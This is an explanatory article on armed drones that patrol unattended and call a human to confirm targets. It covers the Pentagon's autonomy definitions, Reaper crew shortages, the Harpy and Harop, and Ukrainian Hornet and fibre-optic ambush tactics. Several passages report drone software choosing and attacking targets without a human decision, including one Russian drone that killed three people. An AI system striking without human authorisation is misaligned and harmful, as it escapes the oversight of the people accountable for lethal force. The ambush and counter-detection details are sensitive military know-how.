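# Armed drones that patrol unattended and call a human to confirm targets: how they change operations and oversight

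## What a call-home drone is

A call-home drone is an armed drone that searches an area, or waits in one place, without a person watching it, and contacts a person only when its software finds a possible target. The person looks at what the drone has sent and approves or refuses a strike. Earlier armed drones, such as the American Predator and Reaper, needed a distant crew to fly them and watch their video throughout the flight. If nobody has to watch the search, a force could keep more armed drones out, leave them in place for longer and send them to areas where it would not have committed a crew. However, the person who approves the strike has seen nothing of the hours before the call.

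Armed forces already use some parts of this design and have tried others in exercises. No public account describes a weapon that combines all of them. As a result, much of the debate is extrapolation from the parts.

### One mission, from launch to strike

Suppose a brigade wants to stop mobile missile launchers from using a road behind the front. The steps in this example follow functions and limits in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09.

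A commander first sets the stretch of road, the hours when the drone may attack and the kind of vehicle it should look for. These limits matter a good deal later, when no person is watching. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and the operator intended.

A unit then launches the drone or sets it down near the road. After that it operates unattended, which means it steers itself or stays where it is, and nobody watches its camera feed. The person who will take its call may be doing other work or be responsible for several drones at once.

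Onboard software compares the camera's images with the vehicle types it was trained to recognise. Most traffic triggers no message. When an object resembles a launcher closely enough, the software marks it as a possible target, tracks it and sends a message to a person. The message would have to include at least an image and a position for the person to judge the target.

The person checks whether the software identified the vehicle correctly, whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby, and whether the rules for that operation allow an attack. If the person approves, the drone can follow the vehicle and strike it. If the person refuses, the drone goes back to searching. If the launcher has left the permitted area or the permitted hours have run out, the directive requires the weapon to break off or get further input from the operator.

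Military planners divide an attack into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) recommend describing a weapon by the phases in which it works alone, since the word "autonomous" by itself gives little information. In the mission above, the drone finds, fixes and tracks, a person takes over for the target phase, and the drone resumes at the engage phase. A Reaper crew, by contrast, takes part in all six phases.

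### The classes of weapon

The American directive contains the most widely quoted definitions. It defines a *remotely operated platform*, a class that includes remotely piloted aircraft, as one "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform".

Once activated, a *semi-autonomous weapon* is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets and report them to the operator, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

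An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version of this definition, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time, had "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

Human-supervised weapons, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", are a type of autonomous weapon. They select and attack targets by themselves, but a person can step in and stop them. Unlike a semi-autonomous weapon, a supervised weapon attacks if the person does nothing. "Fully autonomous", a phrase common in journalism, usually refers to autonomous weapons without such supervision.

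Many writers instead describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they use "on the loop" in different ways. *Warfare* (2026), a handbook entry on autonomous weapons, uses it to mean semi-autonomous. Most military writers use it for supervised weapons, which the Pentagon classes as autonomous. Two people can therefore agree that a drone has a human on the loop and disagree about whether it may kill without an order.

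Governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, had discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade when their expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told delegates soon afterwards that the report includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons meant to stay useful for years, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

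The agreed wording, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, covers any system "capable of" finding a target, choosing it and attacking it with fatal results without a human operator stepping in. The American definition is similar but also covers weapons that only damage equipment. Lundgren and Wood think the new wording is still far too broad, because a weapon built only to hit equipment can also kill, for example when debris falls on a town.

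The paragraph mattered a great deal to the participants. In August, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, urged states not to weaken or narrow it, since every later provision depends on it. The meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair for the paragraph, dated 31 August, the first day of the final session. The legal duties that follow from the definition are a separate matter, and the states have yet to turn the text into binding rules.

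### Where a call-home drone falls

Four weapons show how the classes apply.

| Weapon | Time with nobody watching | Who selects the target | Where the responsible people are | Class in US terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | None | The crew | Often on another continent | Remotely operated |
| Radar-hunting munition, such as the Israeli Harpy | The whole flight | The weapon, by matching radar signals | At the launch site, with no further part in the attack | Autonomous |
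| Waiting drone watched by its pilot | None | The pilot | Within radio or cable reach | Remotely operated |
| Call-home drone | Hours or days | The person who answers the call | Wherever a link can reach them | Semi-autonomous |

The last row puts the call-home drone in the same category as a Reaper, even though the call-home drone does all the searching and a Reaper does none of it alone. This is because the Pentagon defines "target selection" as identifying a target *for engagement*, so noticing a launcher on a road does not yet count. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, and a call home is such a cue.

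This can be disputed, because *Warfare* describes selection as the ability to locate and identify an object, and engagement as the judgment that the object is a valid target. On that account, the call-home drone has already selected the object when it sends its message, and the person only judges whether it is a valid target. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on whether such weapons are acceptable, observe that software that tracks a target a human has already identified raises far fewer difficulties than a system that finds the target itself and then hands over to a human. The directive puts both kinds of system in the same class.

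The label also depends only on the human confirmation. The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank, so a commander who tells a drone to look for missile launchers has not selected any. If the same drone struck every launcher it recognised without calling anyone, it would be an autonomous weapon, and the difference could be a setting in its software.

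Even when a person confirms a target, it can be unclear whether a drone is still attacking what that person approved. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan is unsure whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, and suggests that doing so would arguably break the link to the human judgment behind the original order. A call-home drone shortens the time between approval and strike, since the person approves a target the drone has in view. The same problem returns if the person approves a whole column and its vehicles split up before the strike.

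Some drones can both call a human for approval and attack without one. The American directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers and users *intend* it to attack, but an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, so such a drone could fit both definitions. The directive deals with this overlap through its approval rules. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. A call-home drone with a setting for attacking when the link fails would, on a plain reading, need the review even if it usually called. The CCW wording, which uses the phrase "capable of", also seems to cover such a drone, but not one that cannot strike without an answer.

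The American directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. It does not require a human to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth, although officials and commentators often cite it. The confirmation step in a call-home drone is therefore a choice by its designers or commanders. The wording given here dates from January 2023, and the definitions may change. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter of 12 June that a presidential memorandum had ordered an update of the directive a week earlier.

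### Endurance, decision and distance

How long a weapon operates unattended, how much it decides, and how far it is from the people responsible for it vary independently, but people who argue about these drones often conflate the three.

*Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes the Magura V7, a 23-foot Ukrainian speedboat that carries anti-aircraft missiles. The boat can linger at sea for days before an ambush, but human pilots control it and it makes no decisions itself. In May 2025 it brought down two Russian Su-30 warplanes. A landmine lasts far longer and involves no person after it is laid, though its "decision" may be no more than a response to pressure. Lundgren and Wood say the usual definition of autonomy covers landmines, but the Pentagon excludes them from its directive.

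A statement that a drone "operates autonomously for days" may therefore refer only to navigation or staying afloat. It doesn't specify who picks the target.

The phrase "AI initiates" is also unclear. A revision of American targeting doctrine in April 2026 describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That description could fit both a call-home drone, because its software starts the exchange with a human, and a supervised weapon that opens fire unless somebody stops it.

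Distance is the least informative of the three, though it has dominated public discussion of drones since the Predator. A Reaper crew may sit thousands of kilometres from the aircraft and still watch everything its camera records. Soldiers who launch a radar-hunting munition may be much closer to the target but have no say in what it hits. The directive's definition of a remotely operated platform requires only that the operator be off board, at any distance.

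The people who shape a call-home drone's strike do not watch its search, and they are separated from the strike partly by time and organisation. The commander chooses the patrol area and hours before any target appears. The person who answers the drone's call may belong to another unit and may never have seen the ground.

According to a United Nations transcript of the September talks, Türkiye's delegation said it understood that the text's references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This is one government's reading, but it would allow a drone to search unattended for hours before a human makes a decision.

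### Which parts are documented

The evidence is strongest for the separate parts of a call-home drone. Remotely piloted aircraft and munitions that home on radar signals without further orders have been used in combat for decades. The Magura attacks show that a remotely controlled weapon can lie in wait for a long time and then attack successfully. The evidence for onboard target recognition is weaker. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, in Foreign Affairs, reports that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but this is a manufacturer's account of its own product.

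Exercises have included a handover from software to people. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* describes ASGARD, a British system tested in Estonia. Helsing's software identified targets, which then went to a further stage for legal review, an estimate of likely harm to civilians and the choice of a weapon. That resembles the second half of a call-home mission. The published description does not mention a drone left to search by itself for days, and the exercise involved no enemy fire.

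DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Tan knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct official denial that it has. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but the United States could have call-home drones without contradicting that statement. There are no public figures on how long a complete call-home drone searches unattended, how often it calls, or how many of its calls people refuse.

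## The crews that limited earlier armed drones

The public record on the Predator and the Reaper shows that each patrol took far more people than the two at the controls. The US Air Force was short of those people for more than a decade.

### How one patrol worked

A combat air patrol, which the Air Force also calls a combat line, keeps one drone in the air for a particular region around the clock. Two crews shared every flight, each with a pilot, who flew the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who steered its cameras. The launch crew, at an airfield overseas, handled takeoff by direct radio link. A crew in the United States then flew the mission by satellite link, and the launch crew took back control for the landing. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's auditors, this split kept most of the staff out of the war zone and let the Air Force fly many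 aircraft from one place.

The distant crew also had a mission intelligence coordinator. Before a flight, an analyst briefed all three on possible targets, local armed groups and the terrain, and weather staff judged whether the drone could fly. Clausen counts more than 30 Air Force career fields that played some part in a patrol (*Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*).

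Other analysts watched the video live. One veteran of that work recalled in a Nellis Air Force Base article that nobody could simply take a break, because "you had to have your eyes on the target".

A drone could fly for longer than its crew could work, so a fresh crew took over during the flight. Another drone had to replace it before its fuel ran low. Lieutenant Colonel Rob Perrin, a reservist about to retrain as a Predator pilot, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a drone "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie".

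### The staff behind one, ten and a hundred patrols

In *The Coming Future of Autonomous Drones* (2012), Zenko estimated that one Predator or Reaper patrol took 168 to 190 people. The figure usually given is about 170, as in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. The number had not fallen much by September 2023, when Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told reporters that a Reaper patrol took more than 150 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

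Zenko also estimated how the staff were divided among the distant crews, the launch crews and the analysts. The following numbers apply his shares to 170 people.

| Part of the patrol | Share | 1 patrol | 10 patrols | 100 patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant crews and their support | 30% | 51 | 510 | 5,100 |
| Launch and landing crews and their support | 30% | 51 | 510 | 5,100 |
| Video and signals analysts and their support | 40% | 68 | 680 | 6,800 |
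| Total | 100% | 170 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

The figures in the last column are probably a little high, because they come from simple multiplication and large fleets can share airfields and analysts. Even so, the Air Force had only 1,768 drone pilots of all kinds in December 2019.

A drone that searched unattended would remove most of the work in the first and third rows, which together hold 70 percent of the staff, but much less of the work in the second. If it still flew from a runway, people would have to arm, fuel, repair and launch it, so a hundred patrols might need about 5,000 people at airfields, plus whoever answered the calls. This projection from 2012 figures understates the staff needed, because the first and third rows include mechanics and administrators whose jobs would not all disappear.

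### The shortage

From 2007 the Air Force flew more patrols than it could properly staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Larry Spencer, then the service's vice chief of staff, said in about early 2015 that it had been flying 65 patrols with the resources for 55. At 170 people each, the ten extra patrols required the work of about 1,700 people. The Air Force covered the gap by borrowing pilots from other aircraft and working its own crews harder. Forty percent of the drone instructors were also flying real missions, which left them less time to train people who could relieve them. Only a fifth of the first graduates of the drone pilot school said they would take a bonus to stay.

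Air Force leaders quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Help for the Crispy RPA Force* said drone pilots were flying 900 to 1,100 hours a year, compared with 200 to 300 for pilots of crewed aircraft. Keeping one pilot's seat filled day and night for a year takes 8,760 hours, which would require eight to ten people flying as much as the drone pilots, or 29 to 44 flying as much as pilots of crewed aircraft.

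Hiring more pilots did not end the Air Force's shortage of drone crews, according to GAO's 2020 report. In August 2015 the service had 908 active-duty pilots for its attack drones and funding for 1,168. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots, but the number of funded posts had risen to 1,652, so a fifth were still empty. Sensor operators were scarcer, with 919 people for 1,277 posts. Part of the reason was that in 2017 the service decided to give drone units regular periods away from combat, so it needed more crews to fly the same number of patrols. Its training unit was also still calculating how many instructors it needed based on a 49-day course, although the course had grown to 83 days.

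In May 2024, Air Force officials told GAO that the service was no longer short of drone personnel because so many had chosen to stay.

### Where the patrols could go

The Air Force flew 33 combat lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015, but regional commanders still wanted more. In 2016, the general in charge of its combat forces told senators there was "an insatiable demand" for the drones. So the Air Force had to find people before it could start a new patrol. An officer at the wing that flew many of the drones told Clausen that, before planning a mission, his staff had to work out "where we're going to get the manpower". They then needed a launch site, control stations and aircraft, and airspace plans and rules of engagement for any new region.

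Putting a patrol over one place often meant taking it from another. For nearly two decades the main user was Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The published totals do not show which requests from other regions the Air Force refused, so they cannot be used to map the places that went unwatched. They also do not show whether the shortage limited the use of force.

Distance from a base also mattered. GAO's definition of a combat line includes the time a drone spends flying to and from its area. A Reaper that stays up for 24 hours can watch an area for 20 hours if its airfield is two hours away, but for only eight if the airfield is eight hours away. It needs a crew for all 24 hours in both cases. Neither more crews nor software would solve that problem unless the drone could start closer to its target or land and wait there.

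General Atomics built the Reaper for skies without serious air defences, and the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has shown the danger of flying it elsewhere. During the heaviest fighting, about a dozen Reaper orbits were over Iran at once, looking for missile launchers and other moving targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*. That was roughly a fifth of the 56 orbits the Air Force maintained worldwide. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the service's chief of staff, said no other aircraft came close to the Reaper's number of strikes.

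By mid-August the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers in the war, about a quarter of its fleet of some 185, according to a Washington Post investigation reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Iranian air defences brought down many of them, and Iranian attacks on bases destroyed others on the ground. An unspecified number crashed after the link to their operators failed. In June, The Washington Times (2026) had also reported 45 losses, but that figure covered the whole Middle East since 2017 and included 17 Reapers lost to the Houthi movement in Yemen.

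The Air Force's Reaper fleet was shrinking before the war. It had 230 Reapers in September 2024, according to Task & Purpose, and 182 in October 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. Shortly before the fighting began, it had about 165. In May 2026, a general told senators that about 135 remained, below the long-standing minimum of 189, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). None of the Marine Corps' 20 Reapers was among the August losses, so those losses would leave the Air Force with about 120.

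In May the Air Force was still flying all 56 lines, but with about 2.4 aircraft for each instead of the 3.4 the floor would have allowed. The service now had enough crews but was short of aircraft, and General Atomics had fewer than ten new or company-owned Reapers of the same model to sell. This weakens the simplest case for unattended search. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who commanded Reaper units, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that any aircraft is very vulnerable while it circles an area looking for mobile launchers. Taking the crew off the search does not make the drone harder to hit, so it helps mainly if the drones are also cheap enough to lose or can wait somewhere safer than the open sky.

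### Attempts to relieve the crews

The Air Force first tried to give one pilot several aircraft. In March 2006 it began using a system over Iraq designed to let one pilot control up to four Predators, attacking a target with one while the other three circled fixed sites. As Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* explains, each aircraft kept its own sensor operator. Four Predators needed five people at the controls instead of eight, but just as many analysts and mechanics as before.

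The system did not become the normal way to fly. In 2009 General Norton Schwartz, then the chief of staff, complained that each crew still flew only one Predator. He called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" in a speech covered by SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009). Ten years later a General Atomics manager told Janes that no customer had been willing to adopt an earlier multi-aircraft system, apparently this one.

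By then the company was offering a new version that let one pilot manage several Reapers in transit or on routine surveillance. If one of them had to make a strike, the pilot passed it to a separate control station with a full crew, according to UAS Vision. This resembles a drone calling a human to confirm a target, since the full crew joined only for a strike. But a person was in charge of the aircraft throughout, and the saving in crews depended on strikes being rare enough for a few spare crews to cover many drones.

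In December 2023, Special Operations Command went further in a test that gave one pilot and one sensor operator three Reapers. They flew the aircraft for about 30 minutes, moved their orbits and practised basic camera control, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Take-offs and landings were done from ordinary control stations. The test showed that two people could keep three aircraft in the air, but not that they could search three areas properly for a whole shift or manage an attack in one of them.

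Take-off and landing by satellite reduced the need for local launch crews. In July 2023, student crews in New Mexico launched, flew and landed two Reapers at a base in North Dakota without any pilot near the runway. An autopilot handled the take-offs and landings, which had needed a local crew. Mechanics still had to be there, but a unit could move to a new airfield with less equipment and fewer people.

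Neither change helped the analysts much, and they made up the largest share of the staff. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, proposed using software to help them, assigning one operator to several aircraft, and monitoring the aircraft's condition automatically. It wanted a human to keep control of critical decisions such as weapons release. The board noted, in a passage that appears in Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, that the Air Force had called staffing its unmanned aircraft its most critical staffing problem.

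Several projects then moved some of the analysis onto the aircraft. In CODE, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, groups of drones divided a mission among themselves under one human commander, and in flight tests they continued to cooperate after losing communications. Agile Condor, which flew on a Reaper in 2020, put a powerful computer in a pod on the aircraft so that software could sort sensor data in flight and send back what looked important. Smart Sensor aimed to let the Reaper's sensors find objects of interest. These projects came closest to a drone that reports only when it detects something, but they were development work and did not replace the crews. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), the Air Force's fact sheet as of January, still describes a crew in the United States that controls the entire mission.

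The losses over Iran have made the Air Force hurry a successor to the Reaper, the Massed Modular Aircraft. It plans to buy at least 180 at about $10 million each, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). That price excludes weapons and sensors, and sensors push the price of a fully equipped Reaper towards $50 million. Cheaper sensors could make a drone worse at searching alone. Cantwell noted that the cheaper drones already in use or nearing service lack the sensors to find a target and complete an attack by themselves.

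Cheap aircraft may also move work back to the airfield. When the Air Force asked companies in April for ideas for an inexpensive surveillance drone, it set a minimum of four hours over the target area and a goal of 20. At the four-hour minimum, one continuous patrol would need six flights a day, and people would have to launch and recover the aircraft each time.

Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, wants 500 of the new aircraft by 2032, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028*. At the Reaper's ratio of aircraft to patrols, that would be enough for about 150 to 210 patrols, which would need 25,000 to 35,000 people at the Reaper's staffing levels. Meink calls the design an "autonomous strike platform" and Air & Space Forces Magazine has described it as semi-autonomous, but neither description makes clear whether a person will watch while the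 aircraft searches.

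## Waiting for a target in the air and on the ground

Besides the Reaper, armed forces already use two kinds of expendable weapon that can wait for a target. Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Waiting drones land near a road and stay there until a vehicle passes. Neither is a complete call-home drone, but they provide most of the combat evidence on how one might perform.

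### Harpy and Harop

Israel built the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles to defeat air defences. The Harpy was meant to both find and attack a radar by itself, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). China bought some in 1995. The export database behind DIMSE's *The Harpy* records that the United States asked Israel to seize them when they came back for an upgrade in 2004, and that Israel returned them without upgrading them.

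Before launch, the crew assigns the Harpy an area to search. It flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then switches on a sensor that picks up radar signals. If it cannot find the kind of radar at the top of its list, it looks for the next kind. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) explains that the crew knows what class of target the Harpy will attack but not which radar. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, still advertises it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" (*HARPY*, 2025).

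Radars suit this kind of search because a working radar sends out a signal that software can compare with a list of known signals. A military lorry is harder to identify because it sends out no such signal and may look much like a civilian one.

Even so, few states copied the design. *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called this curious, since the technology was not very sophisticated and was already several decades old. Germany, Britain and the United States had all started similar projects and cancelled them. SIPRI attributes the cancellations to cost, technical problems and controversy over letting a weapon choose its targets. It adds that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. In 2017 SIPRI knew of only four loitering munitions in service that could find,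 track and attack a target without help, all of them Israeli.

It is also uncertain how often anyone has used the Harpy this way. IAI claims more than 40 years of operational experience, although SIPRI dates the first generation of loitering munitions to the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites the Red Cross's view that it remains unclear whether forces have fielded weapons like the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

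The Harop, a later weapon from the same company, has cameras as well as a radar seeker, so it can attack tanks, command posts and supply depots. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises nine hours of searching "without prior intelligence" about where the targets are. An operator supervises the weapon and can stop an attack until a few seconds before impact, then tell the Harop to go on circling or destroy itself. SIPRI also lists a fully autonomous mode, which seems to be only for attacks on air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in the loop when it used Harops against six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016.

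IAI's description leaves the operator's role unclear. "Man-in-the-loop attack" suggests that a person must approve each strike, but the company also writes that mission control supervises the weapon and may abort it, which suggests a veto. Under the American definitions, the Harop would be semi-autonomous if a person must approve each strike and autonomous if a person can only veto it. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 24 loitering munitions, found that manufacturers advertise most of them as needing approval. IAI does not explain whether someone has to watch the Harop's video for all nine hours. If someone does, the weapon saves no watching time compared with a Reaper.

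### Ukraine's Hornets

The Hornet is a small American attack drone with a propeller and a camera. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, grew out of a project founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Ukrainian units have had Hornets since the spring of 2025, and early in 2026 they began sending modified ones far behind the front. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them "towards a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let software guide them onto any military targets they find (Teslova, 2026).

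An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, which developed the tactic, described it in an interview for TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit is responsible for a section of road. Intelligence staff tell the unit which types of vehicle and cargo have priority, and it sends its drones to that section in "hunting mode". The commander therefore chooses a place and a class of target before any particular vehicle is in view, much as in a call-home mission.

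A person normally chooses the target. The Hornet's software marks possible targets in green on the operator's screen. The one the operator picks turns red, and the drone then steers itself into it. Forsal's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy* (2026) attributes this description to Julian Röpke, a journalist at the German newspaper Bild. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) also reports that the software prompts the operator, who decides what to attack.

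But the Azov officer said that the software can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it with no human involvement. His corps leaves the decision to the operator by policy, because "we do not want to over rely on the artificial intelligence". He also said that a person "usually" takes the final decision and that the whole process could run without one "if necessary".

So there is good evidence that a person confirms most of one corps's strikes, but no public evidence that a person confirms every Hornet strike. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). That could mean that software guided the last part of the dive after a person had approved it, or that software also chose the target.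 Shumlianskyi, working partly from Russian studies of wreckage, mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, but it is not known whether an operator or the software made the change. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Russian drone attacked without a person's decision. A later section discusses this kind of weapon.

The Hornet searches for much less time than people imagine a call-home drone would. With a range of a little over 200 kilometres, it can fly for about two hours at the cruising speed Shumlianskyi gives. Ten thousand such flights over three months would keep an average of nine drones in the air, and Ukraine could easily find an operator for each. But hundreds of drones launched together, as Brown describes, would need hundreds of operators unless the software did the searching. The Azov officer gave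 simultaneous launches as one benefit of the AI. The published accounts show that operators receive live video, but not whether anyone watches it before the software marks a target.

### Drones that land and wait

The drones that do most of the killing near the front in Ukraine are much smaller first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers one through its camera and crashes it into the target. It can typically fly for 20 minutes or less, so it cannot circle until a target turns up, according to the technology writer David Hambling, quoted in Isegoria's *These perch-and-wait ambushes are interesting for what they do not show* (2025).

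Landing removes most of that limit, because an FPV drone uses most of its power to stay in the air. On the ground, its battery has to run only the camera and the link to the pilot. Many waiting drones are connected to their pilots by an optical fibre that unwinds behind them. The fibre needs less power than a radio transmitter and gives off no radio signal for the other side to detect or jam.

Ukrainian crews seem to have been the first to have drones lie in wait beside roads. Russian military bloggers were warning about the tactic in November 2023, according to Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road*. Russian forces then made it routine by using fibre-optic drones. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drones use fiber optics for deadly ambush tactics* (2025), the Ukrainian member of parliament Roman Kostenko admitted that Russia was ahead. The Lithuanian manufacturer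 RSI Europe dates widespread use to the summer of 2025.

Reports of how long the drones can wait differ enormously:

- A Canadian drone specialist told Trench Art that drones on a fibre could wait for up to 12 hours.
- RSI Europe's product analyst, Mindaugas Malcius, put the theoretical limit at a week, but said that operators usually need four to eight hours.
- A representative of the Ukrainian company TAF Industries recommended a maximum of 72 hours and said that some of its drones had stood for two weeks, according to dev.ua's *Enemy drones-zduns*.
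- Yurii Fedorenko, who commands Ukraine's Achilles drone regiment, also gave a figure of up to two weeks, reported by the news agency UNIAN. He called it a declared time, and he did not describe a wait that had lasted so long.

Unlike a drone on a shorter wait, one that stands by a road for two weeks has not necessarily been searching the whole time. TAF's system saves power by turning off everything except the radio receiver, so the drone cannot see the road while it waits. Somebody has to notice the target by other means and wake the drone. A Ukrainian soldier told the broadcaster Suspilne that his unit had done this with ordinary radio-controlled drones. He said a second drone watched from above, and when a vehicle came, the crew decided whether to attack it or wait for the next one.

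Targets have little time to escape once a drone takes off. Fedorenko put the time between take-off and impact at 30 to 40 seconds. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, call sign Michael, said that people had only a few seconds to react after the launch.

Michael estimated that up to 10 percent of fibre-optic drones now go to ambushes and that the share is growing, according to another UNIAN report summarising a Forbes interview. This is one commander's impression and excludes radio-controlled drones, though it fits Malcius's view that the tactic is spreading, "but not explosively". A waiting drone costs more than an ordinary FPV drone and carries a smaller explosive charge because of its extra equipment. Malcius said that units therefore save them for valuable targets, but in one early Ukrainian video three drones attacked a single vehicle with no passengers or cargo.

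### Roads closed to supply

Waiting drones seem to have had their greatest effect in Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian troops crossed the border there in August 2024 and held a pocket of territory for about seven months. Their supplies came along one road, from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha.

In late February 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon arrived. Within a few days it destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian vehicles on the road, according to Trench Art. Andrew Perpetua, an analyst of the war, said that Rubicon concentrated its drones on stretches only 100 to 300 metres long and often attacked in groups. Some drones waited near the road, while others landed on it and blew up under passing vehicles. The Ukrainians withdrew in March.

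Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and quotes a Ukrainian medic who said "our logistics just collapsed". Neither Sutea nor Trench Art separates the ambushes from attacks by drones already in flight, and Russian ground troops were also attacking the pocket. It is reasonable to conclude that waiting drones helped to cut the road, but not that they did so alone. The Russians also had only one road to watch. A force supplied by several roads could have switched to another or made the drone crews spread out.

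Drones later made supply difficult in places with more than one road. In 2025 a Ukrainian regional governor, Vadym Filashkin, said that Russian drones "fully control" several highways in the Donetsk region. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, takes this to mean that Russia could stop Ukraine from using the roads without sending troops to occupy them. Ukrainian officials put nets over the highways. They also had trouble getting humanitarian and medical aid into Kostyantynivka, Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad.

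Ukraine's Hornets put similar pressure on Russian supply routes from the air. Russia had to shorten its convoys, and the governor it installed in occupied Kherson restricted civilian traffic, according to Origo's *Komoly bajba kerülhet Oroszország, új fegyvert vetett be Ukrajna* (2026), citing the BBC. The Azov officer described Russian soldiers with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads. Some Russian lorries have white stripes or swirls over their green paint, apparently to confuse the recognition software.

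Both armies now search a road for waiting drones before using it. Danylo Borysenko, an intelligence officer in Ukraine's Rubizh brigade, said his side has to fly along the route before every supply run, which takes "great effort, time and equipment". Fedorenko's regiment follows a set procedure before it sends out a soldier, a vehicle or a ground robot. At night, patrol drones look for heat from the waiting drones' electronics, which stay warm even in standby. Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed* describes how a Ukrainian assault brigade found several drones in ambush along one road in October 2025 and destroyed them before they took off. Infantry sometimes cut the drones' optical fibres, and some crews have begun to sweep the road with lasers that damage the fibre or the optical sensors at its ends.

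A count of destroyed vehicles would miss part of this tactic's effect. Once the tactic is common, soldiers have to check all roads, even those with no drone on them. An army can therefore slow traffic on many roads by placing a few drones, and clearing the roads takes the enemy's drones and pilots away from other tasks.

Ukrainian sources cited by dev.ua say that Russian forces also place waiting drones near the front to target civilians, including along routes that civilian cars use. The report does not give a number of victims. In most places where these drones operate, civilian drivers cannot know whether a road is safe and have no patrol to check it first.

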